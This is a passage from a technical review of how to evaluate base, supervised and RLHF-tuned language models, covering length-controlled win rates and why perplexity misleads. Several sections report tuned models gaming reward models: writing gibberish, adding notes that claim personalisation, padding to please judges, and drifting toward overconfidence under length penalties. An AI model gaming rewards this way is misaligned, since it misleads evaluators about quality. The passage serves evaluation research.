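The bottom row of the table shows this test. When told to write at least three sentences, the supervised model wrote a short answer 15% of the time, so it complied 85% of the time. The RLHF-tuned model complied only 45% of the time. Averaged over the two instructions, compliance is 70% for the supervised model, 62.5% for the RLHF-tuned model and 51.5% for the base model. A model that ignored the instruction would average exactly 50%, however often it wrote short answers, because every answer satisfies one of the two criteria and fails the other. In this example,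 the RLHF-tuned model gives more short answers, but the supervised model follows length instructions better.

The 50% benchmark is valid only if the two criteria are exact opposites. "Formal" and "funny" are not, since an answer can be both or neither. For criteria like these, the tester should report the two rates separately, each beside the corresponding rate without an instruction.

*Inverse IFEval* applies the reversed half of this test on a larger scale. It has 1,012 instructions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. They go against conventions in the example answers used for supervised fine-tuning, for example by requiring advice without bullet points or code without comments. On the English half, the best model, OpenAI's o3 at its high setting, scored 75.7%. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct scored 40.3%, but its results varied widely by type: 85.4% for leaving comments out of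 code, and about 22% each for unconventional formatting and deliberately wrong answers.

These models are now old, but the differences between types still show that a model can drop one habit on request and keep another, so a reversal test on length can't replace one on formatting. *Inverse IFEval* attributes the failures to supervised fine-tuning. Its results can't establish this, because it tested only finished models and a habit could have come from any stage of training. Running the same instructions on base, supervised and RLHF-tuned checkpoints would show at which stage the habit appeared.

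Some failures may also be intended. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0% on deliberately wrong answers, possibly because it was trained to be truthful. Preferences about length or tone suit a reversal test better because users might reasonably want either direction.

### Positive and descriptive continuations

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of tuning towards a stated preference in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They wanted a model to continue passages from novels in a "positive and happy" or "vividly descriptive" way. Labellers saw a passage with four possible continuations and followed written instructions to pick the one that best fitted the preference. When judging descriptiveness, for instance, they were to count only physical details. The researchers trained a reward model on about 5,000 choices for each style, then tuned a 774-million-parameter version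 of GPT-2 against it with a KL penalty.

In the final test, three labellers judged continuations of each of 1,024 passages. At least two of the three preferred the tuned model's continuation on 88% of passages for positive tone and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices instead of 5,000 made almost no difference.

Ziegler and colleagues call their comparison model "zero-shot", but they had already trained it further on a collection of books. That training taught it to continue novels rather than answer requests, so it is neither a plain base model nor a supervised model in the usual sense. This makes the comparison fairer, since both models had been trained on the genre and the gain comes from the preference training alone.

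The 88% is also a preference rate rather than a compliance rate, because labellers chose the more positive of the available continuations, and that one could still have been gloomy. To measure compliance, the researchers would have needed to ask whether each continuation was positive on its own. The same group of labellers provided both the training choices and the final verdicts. As Ziegler and colleagues point out, this shows that the model learned to satisfy these particular labellers, who may have had quirks.

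A further comparison shows the risk of using a classifier to score a preference. The researchers tuned another model to score well on a classifier that was trained on Amazon product reviews and estimated how positive a text was. Labellers preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of cases. A classifier that worked well on product reviews was evidently a poor substitute for people's judgement of whether a passage in a novel was happy.

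These models received no instruction when generating text, so a tester couldn't reverse the preference by rewording the prompt. The researchers once reversed it by accident, when a bug flipped the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Training then pushed the model toward the lowest score, while its output remained natural language. Labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, however cheerful, and the model soon produced only sexually explicit text. The score combined tone and decency, and the lowest scores reflected decency. Scoring the two separately would have shown this.

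### A normative framework as the stated preference

A stated preference can cover much more than tone. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (the September 2026 study whose assessors differed widely in their use of "both fail") started from principles grounded in Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Under these principles, an answer should, for example, distinguish positions that scholars broadly share from minority views, and put religious concepts in their historical context. Over about a year, seven experts wrote or approved some 2,800 example answers and assembled 5,400 preference pairs.

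The study's "Baseline" started as a 4B Gemma 3 model with extra pretraining in Arabic and English, then went through full supervised fine-tuning and DPO without the experts' data, so it is not a base model. "SFT-Only" went through the same two stages, with the experts' example answers added to the supervised data. "SFT+DPO" also used the experts' preference pairs. Because all three models had both kinds of training, the comparisons isolate the effect of the experts' data, but they can't show what supervised fine-tuning or preference training adds to a base model.

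The three assessors, all senior experts, judged each pair of models blind on the same 150 prompts. This gave 450 judgements for every comparison except one, which had 448.

| Comparison | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline v SFT-Only | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| Baseline v SFT+DPO | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| SFT-Only v SFT+DPO | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

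The example answers clearly made a difference, although they were only about 0.1% of the supervised training data. The preference pairs may have had a further effect, but the last comparison was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* calculated this p-value after reducing the three judgements on each prompt to a majority verdict.

Differences in answer length complicate the main result. The Baseline's answers averaged 152 words, SFT-Only's 340 and SFT+DPO's 335. SFT-Only wrote the longer answer on 79% of prompts, and it tended to win more often when the difference in length was greater (a correlation of 0.36). Some of the extra length comes from following the framework, since explaining a scholarly dispute takes space. The experts may also have liked longer answers for their own sake, and the study acknowledges that it can't separate the two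 effects. Length can't explain SFT+DPO's small lead over SFT-Only, because their average lengths are nearly equal.

The experts also judged the answers on more than the stated preference. Their guidelines listed six criteria in rough order of priority, with factual correctness first, consistency with the framework second, and qualities such as completeness and usefulness after that. An expert could therefore prefer an answer that fitted the framework less well but contained fewer errors. The judgements are a good measure of which answer these experts preferred overall, but to measure agreement with the framework, the experts would have had to score each answer separately on that criterion. They had also helped to write the framework, so they were well qualified to apply it, but outsiders might read it differently.

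### Published specifications and users' own preferences

AI developers now publish long documents about how their models should behave, which testers can use as stated preferences. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models against documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They split the documents into 118 statements and used GPT-4.1 to write test prompts, keeping 20 for each statement. A model judge decided whether each answer complied. When each developer's own model was the judge, Anthropic's model complied with its developer's document 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%.

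Those figures can't be used to rank the developers by how well their models behave, because each model was judged against a different document. They also depend on the prompts, which Ahmed and colleagues chose to draw out both good and bad answers.

One of their examples shows how a criterion can fail a good answer. OpenAI's document asked models to try to prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. When models explained how to perform CPR in an emergency, the judges marked the answers as non-compliant. The judges had applied the criterion correctly, but its wording worked against its purpose of preventing harm. Testers should therefore reread the failed answers before blaming the model for a low compliance rate.

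Guo and Wolfe tried to catch such errors before running their test. For each prompt they wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the scoring note led to the same verdict. Where it didn't, they looked for the mistake in the note, the model judge's reading of it or the human label. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking was also the judge, so another judge needs to confirm its first place. The older models were also at a disadvantage, because OpenAI had changed the document after training them.

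Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute percentages too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases arise. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, doubts that even a difference between 95% and 98% is necessarily meaningful, and warns that pressure to show high compliance could lead developers to write vaguer documents or leave out the hard parts. Comparing three checkpoints from one lineage avoids many of these problems, provided the criteria, prompts and judge are the same for all three and nobody edits the criteria after seeing the results.

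Where a user states a preference in a conversation affects whether a model follows it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tested ten models on preferences that users had mentioned earlier in a conversation. Without a reminder, accuracy fell below 10% once the conversation passed ten turns, but reminders in the prompt helped. These are early 2025 models, but a tester can confuse forgetting a preference with disregarding it in any model. To measure obedience, a tester should put the preference next to the question and test long conversations separately.

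### When an empty answer complies

Critics of compliance scoring can fairly object that a narrow criterion, such as using fewer than three sentences, rewards answers nobody would want, and that training towards it will produce more of them. "I don't know", a wrong answer and a string of nonsense can all meet that criterion.

A tuned model can earn a higher reward without giving better answers. When Ziegler and colleagues tuned a model to score well on the review classifier without a KL penalty, it wrote gibberish full of upbeat words, with phrases such as "easily easily easily". The failure was subtler with the conventional reward model used by Zhu and colleagues, where the tuned model learned to add a note claiming that the answer took the user's background into account. The note raised the reward without making the answer any more personal.

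The remedy is to pair the criterion with a judgement of overall quality. In the invented test, suppose raters also decide whether each compliant answer is correct and useful. The supervised model complied on 220 of the 400 questions, and 212 of those answers pass. The RLHF-tuned model complied on 320, and 256 of those pass. The share of answers that are compliant, correct and useful is 53% for the supervised model and 64% for the RLHF-tuned one, so the gain falls from 25 percentage points to 11.

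A joint pass rate is safer here than a weighted average, in which a very high compliance score can make up for a useless answer. The tester should also report how many good answers failed the criterion. If many did, the criterion may have the same fault as the one about CPR.

The quality judgement has to cover something that the criterion doesn't. Ziegler and colleagues also trained models to summarise, and told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. The model tuned on human choices alone learned to copy, and on news articles 98% of the sentences in its summaries were copied from the source. This kept the summaries accurate. The researchers found 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 19 of 30 from a supervised model. But labellers also preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 84% of articles. The researchers suspect that some labellers were using copying as a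 quick test of accuracy. If so, the overall vote partly measured accuracy again. Having different raters judge quality, with questions about coverage and usefulness, makes this less likely.

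## Separating quality from length

RLHF-tuned models often write longer answers than the supervised models they started from, and both people and reward models tend to rate longer answers higher. A win for the tuned model may therefore be due to better writing, greater length, or both. The four main methods of controlling for length each rely on an assumption that may be false.

### How length affects scores and votes

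RLHF can make a model's answers much longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO. The average answer on WebGPT, a set of open-ended questions with human preference labels, grew from 100 to 230 tokens.

Much of this comes from their reward models. An answer's length and its score had a correlation of between 0.55 and 0.72 in the three settings they studied. When they rebalanced the training pairs so that longer answers had no advantage, the correlation disappeared on WebGPT, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. The model seems to have learned little about what people preferred apart from length.

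A reward model can learn to favour longer texts even when the preferred texts in its training data are shorter on average. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, trained one on pairs in which the preferred texts averaged 623 tokens and the others 707, with the prompt included. Its scores still had a correlation of 0.53 with length on a standard benchmark, and a debiasing method lowered this only to 0.47. Some of the correlation may be legitimate, since people often prefer detailed answers, which tend to be longer.

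Judges also differ in how they respond to length. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) compared GPT-5.1's choices with Reddit users' preferences between comments giving academic advice. The users tended to prefer concise, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 favoured longer and more formal ones. A tester should estimate the effect of length from the same judges who produced the win rate, because a correction based on a model judge's votes could push a human win rate in the wrong direction.

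### Regression at equal length

The first method fits a logistic regression to the judges' choices. For models A and B, it assumes that

logit P = b_A − b_B + g log(len_A / len_B)

Here P is the probability that a judge prefers A's answer, and logit P is the log-odds, log[P / (1 − P)]. The two lengths are those of the answers to the same prompt, and g measures how strongly judges respond to relative length. When the answers are equally long, the length term is 0, so A's remaining lead is b_A − b_B.

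Suppose the regression gives b_A − b_B = 0.20 and g = 0.6. If A's answer is twice as long as B's, the right-hand side is 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.62, and A wins 65% of the time. If the answers are equally long, it is 0.20, and A wins 55% of the time. If A's answer is half as long as B's, A wins only 45% of the time.

The formula assumes that every doubling of relative length has the same effect, whether an answer grows from 50 words to 100 or from 1,000 to 2,000. It also assumes that the prompts on which A writes much more than B are otherwise like the rest. If A writes most where it is strongest, the estimated effect of length will include some of A's ability.

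Length control also costs precision, especially when one model nearly always writes more. If m is the average of log(len_A / len_B) over n pairs and s is its standard deviation, the standard error of b_A − b_B is roughly

√[ (1 + m² / s²) / (n P (1 − P)) ]

If A's answers are typically twice as long across 1,000 pairs, m is 0.69. With s = 0.3, A's answer is between about 1.5 and 2.7 times as long in two thirds of the pairs. The standard error is then 0.17, and the 95% interval for the equal-length win rate is 47% to 63%, compared with 62% to 68% for the raw win rate of 65%. The equal-length interval is wider because few pairs have answers of equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate. With more varied lengths (s = 0.7), the equal-length interval narrows to 50% to 59%.

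### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known length control belongs to AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark in which a language model judges each tested model's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. Under the original scoring, a model could raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, corrected this with a regression that has three parts. As Zhu and colleagues restate it, the chance that the judge prefers model m to baseline b on instruction x is

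q = logistic[ θ_m − θ_b + φ tanh(Δ / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) γ_x ]

The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability. θ_m − θ_b is the difference in general ability. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference across instructions, and φ is the size of the length effect. The last term accounts for the difficulty of each instruction, γ_x, which may affect the two models differently. The benchmark computes the length-controlled win rate by setting the middle term to zero and averaging q over all the instructions. Zhu and colleagues used the recommended "minimal" version, which omits the difficulty term.

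The tanh function levels off, so this method assumes that extra length eventually stops mattering. A length difference of one standard deviation has 76% of the maximum effect, and two standard deviations have 96%. The method also assumes the same φ for every instruction, although users may want a long answer to one question and a short answer to another. Like the simpler regression, it works poorly when one model nearly always writes more. If the differences mostly lie between one and three standard deviations, tanh mostly stays between 0.76 and 0.995, and it is hard to distinguish a length effect from a difference in ability.

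According to *RainbowPO* (2024), length control raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.93 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the correction brings the automatic ranking closer to human votes. But Arena users may favour longer answers too, so the corrected ranking may still partly reflect length. A leaderboard also contains models of very different strengths, so a high correlation is weak evidence of how well the method separates a supervised model from its tuned successor.

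The length correction can be small even when answers differ greatly in length, because its size depends on how much the judge appears to reward length. In the personalisation study by Zhu and colleagues, one tuned model averaged 995 tokens per answer and another 409, but length control changed each model's win rate by less than one percentage point.

Researchers still use AlpacaEval. *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports both raw and length-controlled win rates, with GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline and the judge. Keeping an old judge makes results comparable with earlier ones, but that judge may not be able to distinguish between two strong current models. *AERO* (2026), which presents an RLHF method that needs fewer labels, uses length-controlled AlpacaEval as its main outside test.

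*AERO* also reports results on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts whose official control adjusts for Markdown formatting as well as length. The new method had the highest raw win rate, but after the adjustment the confidence intervals overlapped substantially. The adjusted results therefore don't clearly separate it from the model before this training (18.0% raw, 17.0% adjusted) or the one tuned with online DPO (18.2% raw, 17.7% adjusted).

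A model with slightly higher raw scores may also produce much longer outputs. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B in two ways, one rewarding only quality and the other also giving a bonus to the shorter of the good answers. On the difficult prompts in Arena-Hard-v2, the quality-only model scored 21.03 and the model with the bonus scored 20.40. The quality-only model led in all three training runs, but its outputs, including reasoning, were about a third longer, averaging 7,149 tokens against 5,379. The raw scores are not enough to establish whether it would still lead at equal length.

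### Comparing answers within length bands

In the third method, the tester sorts the answers into bands of similar length and compares the models within each band, which requires no formula for the effect of length. Singhal and colleagues did this with reward scores, using bands 20 tokens wide. They averaged the differences over the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. The table shows their results for WebGPT, for technical questions from Stack Exchange, and for RLCD, a set of conversations with machine-made preference labels.

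| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, supervised | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward score | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain within length bands | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain within bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |

Nearly all the gain in reward on WebGPT came from longer answers. The effect was smaller on Stack, perhaps because the supervised answers were already close to the length limit.

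The 2% estimate is uncertain because the supervised and PPO answers on WebGPT and Stack overlapped little in length, so few length bands contained many answers from both models. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with a stronger KL penalty, which kept the PPO answers on WebGPT to an average of 120 tokens. The share of the gain found within length bands rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain.

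Sorting answers into length bands also mixes different prompts. Suppose a supervised model writes 50 tokens on easy questions and 150 on hard ones, while the tuned model writes 150 on easy questions and 250 on hard ones. The 150-token band then compares the supervised model's answers to hard questions with the tuned model's answers to easy ones. This comparison is valid only if the difference in prompts doesn't matter, which is doubtful for reward scores because their general level can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt.

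A safer method is to compare two answers to the same prompt and keep only the pairs with similar lengths. A variant is to keep only the pairs in which the tuned model's answer is no longer than the other answer. If judges favour longer answers, any remaining length bias then counts against the tuned model.

In *SAGA*, Fakharzadehjahromy, Wiman and colleagues (2026) tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter base model for Nordic languages with DPO, using a grammar parser instead of people to choose the better text in each training pair. Native speakers then compared continuations by the base and tuned models. The tuned model's continuations were longer on average, at 16.4 words against 12.8 in Icelandic and 13.0 against 10.2 in Danish. When its text was not longer, it still won 77% of the judgements that were not ties in Icelandic and 76% in Danish, or 70% and 69% if ties count as half a win.

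A preference for longer text can't explain those wins, but they come from only 19 Icelandic and 14 Danish pairs, and each text was only the end of a single sentence. The result shows that tuning can improve writing without adding words, though a chat model's answers have far more room for padding.

### Asking every model for the same length

The fourth method specifies a length in the prompt, for example "answer in about 100 words", whereas the other methods adjust for length after the models have responded. Every prompt stays in the test, not just the unusual ones where the models happened to write the same amount.

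The method assumes that all models can follow a length instruction, and that doing so doesn't lower the quality of one model's answers more than another's. A base model will often ignore a word count. A tuned model that learned to give long explanations may write a poor short answer because it cuts off a long explanation instead of writing a complete, shorter one. The tester should report the actual lengths of the answers and keep those that missed the target, because dropping them would again limit the comparison to certain prompts.

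Evaluators can usefully ask each model for responses of several lengths, such as 50, 100 and 200 words. If the tuned model wins 60% of the time at every length, it makes better use of the same space. If it wins only at 200 words, its advantage is that it finds more to say. This test doesn't show how the models behave when the prompt specifies no length, so it supplements the ordinary comparison.

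*How2Everything* (2026) applied a similar idea during training, on instructions for everyday tasks. When models were rewarded for keeping their answers near the length of a reference answer, they did so. Without that reward, their answers grew to between 1.34 and 1.53 times the reference length and showed large apparent gains, which the study attributes mostly to models exploiting the judge's preference for longer answers. Unlike asking for a length in the prompt, however, controlling length in training changes the model being tested.

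### Is length a nuisance or part of the improvement?

Everyone in this dispute can accept that tuned models write more and that judges often favour longer answers, but they disagree about what to conclude. Comparing answers at equal length removes the effect of everything that tends to come with length, including useful content. It therefore removes more than the unearned credit that, on one view, judges give longer answers and tuning exploits.

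The opposing view is that holding length fixed can hide a real gain in quality. Short answers often leave out something the reader needs, and when preference training teaches a model to include it, the answer becomes both longer and better. In the study of normative frameworks, for example, explaining a scholarly dispute properly took more space.

A hypothetical test of 100 prompts shows why an overall win rate can't separate quality from length. On 60 prompts, the supervised and tuned models' answers are equally long, and each model wins half the time. On the other 40, the tuned model's answer is twice as long and wins 90% of the time. The tuned model wins 66% of the time overall, but only 50% when the answers are equally long.

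No regression on votes and lengths can show whether the judges preferred the tuned model's answers on those 40 prompts for their content or for their length. If the supervised model left out a necessary step and the tuned model supplied it, the 66% is a fair measure of the improvement and the 50% hides it. The 50% is the fair measure if the tuned model only repeated itself and the judges favoured the extra length. The votes and lengths would be identical in both cases.

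The example also shows that keeping only pairs of equal length selects a non-random set of prompts, those on which the tuned model did not write a longer answer than the supervised model. The supervised answers to these prompts may already have been complete, so a win rate from these pairs may be wrong for other prompts.

In the Reddit study, length explained about a third of the gap between the 6.7B feedback and supervised models. After controlling for length, labellers preferred the feedback model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time, down about 5 percentage points. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* treats length as a trade-off between brevity and coverage, since the best length depends on the summary's purpose. The feedback models improved most on coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary contained, so some of the extra length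 was probably useful content. About two thirds of the gap remained at equal length, so the main result holds whether or not the extra length counts as quality.

Singhal and colleagues ran an experiment that at first seems to support the view of length as a nuisance. They replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

L is a target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and one half as long scores 0.5. The training kept its usual KL penalty. OpenAI models standing in for human judges then compared the answers with the supervised model's, which gave these win rates:

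| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| PPO with length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight supervised answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Training with length as the only reward did about as well as ordinary RLHF, which suggests those reward models were poor measures of quality. Singhal and colleagues caution that the simulated judges may favour length. The models were small and are now old, so the result may not hold for current reward models.

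On WebGPT, answers from length-only training did much better than the longest of eight supervised answers, even though they were shorter on average (118 tokens against 141). The judges therefore can't have been rewarding length alone. A reward for length can also produce useful content as a side effect. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty kept the model away from repetitive text, so the easiest way to write more was to become more descriptive. When they removed the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

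Other results show that much of the extra length is unnecessary. When Singhal and colleagues rescaled the reward during training, the WebGPT answers averaged 128 tokens instead of 230. These shorter answers won 49% of comparisons with those from ordinary PPO, so the extra hundred or so tokens seem to have contributed nothing the judges valued.

Weng, Bi and colleagues give the clearest evidence that what gets cut matters. They shortened Qwen3-4B's output by about 32% in three ways. The method that gave bonuses only to good answers kept the whole average gain from quality-only training. The other two methods, which mixed length into the reward, kept about 75% of it. All three models produced nearly the same number of tokens, so length doesn't explain the difference. The token counts include the model's reasoning, so they don't show how much shorter the final answers became.

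On this evidence, extra length usually brings some real improvement and some padding that sways judges, in proportions that vary with the task. To find the proportions for a particular pair of models, a tester needs more than votes and lengths. One option is to have an editor cut repetition and filler from the tuned model's answers while keeping every fact, then show the shortened versions to new judges. If the tuned model's win rate stays at 65%, the judges were responding to the content, but if it drops to 55%, much of its lead came from padding. The editor may also improve the prose, so they should edit a sample of the supervised model's answers in the same way.

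### What to report

A report should give both the raw and the length-controlled win rate. The raw rate is how often people prefer one model's answers when each model writes as it normally does, which matters most to someone deciding which model to release. The length-controlled rate estimates how much of that preference would remain if the answers were equally long. Anyone who calls it the "true" or "unbiased" win rate is assuming that none of the extra length was useful.

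The lengths themselves belong next to these figures. An average can hide a model that writes the same amount on most prompts and five times as much on a few, so the tester should give the median and the range of the middle half for each model, in words. The share of prompts on which the tuned answer was longer is also useful. For the example in the regression section, the report might read:

- **Raw win rate:** 65% (95% interval 62% to 68%).
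- **Win rate at equal length:** 55% (47% to 63%), by regression on the log of the length ratio.
- **Median length:** 180 words for the tuned model and 90 for the supervised model.
- **Longer answer:** the tuned model's, on 98% of prompts.

The last line is a warning that the equal-length estimate rests on very few comparable pairs. The tester should choose the method of length control before seeing the results, because trying several and reporting only the most favourable would bias the estimate. If a second method produces a clearly different result, the report should include both.

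### When a length penalty creates another bias

Developers can also control length during training by subtracting a penalty for each token from the reward. The tuned and supervised models may then write equally long answers, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that the tuned model can learn to exploit a different weakness of the reward model instead.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was trained with reinforcement learning against a current reward model, four times at each of three levels of length penalty, one of which was zero. With the heaviest penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so testing only those would have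 missed the drop.

Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at their starting levels in the runs without a length penalty, so the penalty probably caused the rise in confidence and the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues explain that hedges add words and tend to lower reward-model scores, so a model trained with a length penalty has two reasons to drop them. Accuracy may also have fallen because shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. These results come from one small model under a heavy penalty (8 points per 100 tokens), so milder penalties may do less harm.

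Length may also be tied to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter on average. A reward for brevity could therefore favour agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training runs.

Standard checks can miss such effects because they test the corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, while training moves the language model towards new ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on that set can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere. They also retested a published correction on five reward models. When answers were pooled across all AlpacaEval prompts, the correction cut the average size of the correlation between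 length and score from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, however, the four strongest reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and in three of them this new bias was larger than the original one.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed one bias without creating another. Length-controlled AlpacaEval scores the tuned model's own answers but doesn't measure whether they have become more confident or more flattering. If a tuned model's developers penalised length, testers should therefore compare it with the supervised model on stated confidence, accuracy on open-ended questions and how often it agrees with a user's mistakes.

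## Why low perplexity under the base model does not mean natural text

Perplexity under the base model shows only how predictable a text is to that model. A tester might use it to check whether tuning has made the answers sound unnatural, because it takes minutes to compute and needs no raters. But tuning can lower perplexity simply by making a model say the same few things, which doesn't make its writing any closer to a person's.

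### How to calculate it

For an answer y of T tokens to a prompt x, the perplexity under a base model p is

PPL = exp[ −(1/T) Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) ], summed over t from 1 to T

A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and perplexity is the exponential of the average surprise. With natural logarithms, surprise is measured in nats.

Suppose a base model gives the four tokens of "The cat sat down" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.8. Their negative log probabilities are 0.69, 2.30, 1.39 and 0.22 nats, which average 1.15, so the perplexity is 3.2. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among three equally likely tokens.

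Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. To compare language models, they score the same human-written text with each one, and a lower perplexity means a better model. To compare texts, they score them all with the same model. A lower perplexity then means a more predictable text, which is not necessarily better.

### Three meanings of "natural"

People call a text natural when it is grammatical, when it resembles what people write, or when it fits the situation. The message "gonna be late, start without me" breaks the rules of formal grammar, but people often write this way and it suits a chat with a friend. "I regret to inform you that my arrival will be delayed" is grammatical and could come from a real business letter, but it would be strange in the same chat. A single perplexity figure can't show which of these criteria a text meets, and perplexity also depends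 on the topic and on how much the text tells the reader.

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argue in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* that a model trained on a very large body of text has learned its common patterns, so perplexity shows how well a new text conforms to them. If those patterns come from human writing, it seems reasonable at first to infer that text with lower perplexity is more like human writing.

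Base models learn mostly from human writing, largely web pages, books and code rather than replies to requests. Some of the training text may also be synthetic, as with the Qwen models discussed earlier. A good base model does give a well-formed sentence a higher probability than the same words in random order.

The most probable text is not necessarily typical. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but a real sequence would have about 60. Similarly, a text made up of the most likely word at every step would be unlike nearly everything in the training data.

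Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, showed this with GPT-2 Large, a base model. They had it continue the openings of 5,000 web documents using different methods of choosing tokens, then measured the perplexity of the continuations under the same model. The last column gives HUSE, which combines human judgements with model probabilities to estimate how hard it is to tell generated text from human text. Higher scores are better.

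| Text | Perplexity | Repetition | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Likeliest token every time | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search (seeks the likeliest whole text) | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Sampling from the 40 likeliest tokens | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the top 95% of probability | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |

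The texts with the lowest perplexity were the most repetitive, and the method whose perplexity was closest to that of human text had the best HUSE score. Holtzman and colleagues conclude that generated text should have a perplexity close to that of human text, not the lowest possible. They suspect that people avoid stating the obvious, and so regularly use less probable, more informative words. Newer models fall into loops less often than GPT-2, but the difference between likely and typical text applies to any model that assigns probabilities.

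### Why the model furthest from the base can score best

Let π be the model that writes the answers and p the base model that scores them. For any answer y,

−log p(y | x) = −log π(y | x) + log[ π(y | x) / p(y | x) ]

Now average both sides over the answers that π writes. The first term on the right becomes π's entropy, H(π), which measures how varied its answers are. The second becomes the KL divergence of π from the base model. So

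average surprise under p = H(π) + KL(π || p)

Dividing each term by the average number of tokens in an answer gives the figures per token. This holds only if the tester divides the total surprise of all the answers by their total number of tokens, rather than averaging the separate perplexities. π must also include the temperature and other sampling settings. At temperature 0, a model has only one answer to each prompt, so its entropy is zero and all the surprise is KL divergence.

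An invented example, in nats per token, shows what this means for the three models.

| Model | Entropy | KL from base | Average surprise | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 20 |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 11 |
| RLHF-tuned | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 6 |

The RLHF-tuned model has moved furthest from the base model, but its text has the lowest perplexity because the text varies so little that the fall in entropy outweighs the rise in KL divergence. If low perplexity meant natural text, each stage of tuning would have made the writing more natural.

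Suppose the base model completes "My favourite season is" with summer 40% of the time, autumn 30%, spring 20% and winter 10%. Its own completions have an average surprise of 1.28 nats, or a perplexity of 3.6. If a tuned model always outputs summer, its completions have a perplexity of only 2.5 under the base model. Each answer is normal on its own, but it would be unusual for everyone in a group of people to give it.

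Yang and colleagues found a two- to fivefold drop in branching factor, which corresponds to a loss of 0.7 to 1.6 nats of entropy per token. Perplexity under the base model would therefore fall unless the KL divergence per token rose by at least as much.

Perplexity can also rise after tuning. A heavily over-optimised model may produce strange text that the base model would almost never write, and then the KL term dominates. A change in perplexity alone therefore doesn't show whether the model has become less varied or has moved back towards the base model. Perplexity can also stay the same when entropy falls sharply and KL rises by the same amount.

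### Low perplexity in text that is less like human writing

Paneru (2026), in *Please Make it Sound like Human*, trained models to rewrite machine-written passages in a human style and measured the perplexity of the results with GPT-2. The human originals had a perplexity of 23.7, compared with 27.2 for rewrites by a fine-tuned BART-large (406 million parameters) and 9.0 for those by a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. If lower perplexity meant more natural text, the Mistral-7B rewrites would be more natural than the human writing they were meant to imitate.

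Its passages were further from human writing on several measures. They averaged 78 words, compared with 51 for the human versions, and scored 0.51 for variety of vocabulary, compared with 0.78. Longer passages tend to repeat more words, so length may explain part of the vocabulary gap. BART-large almost exactly matched the human vocabulary score.

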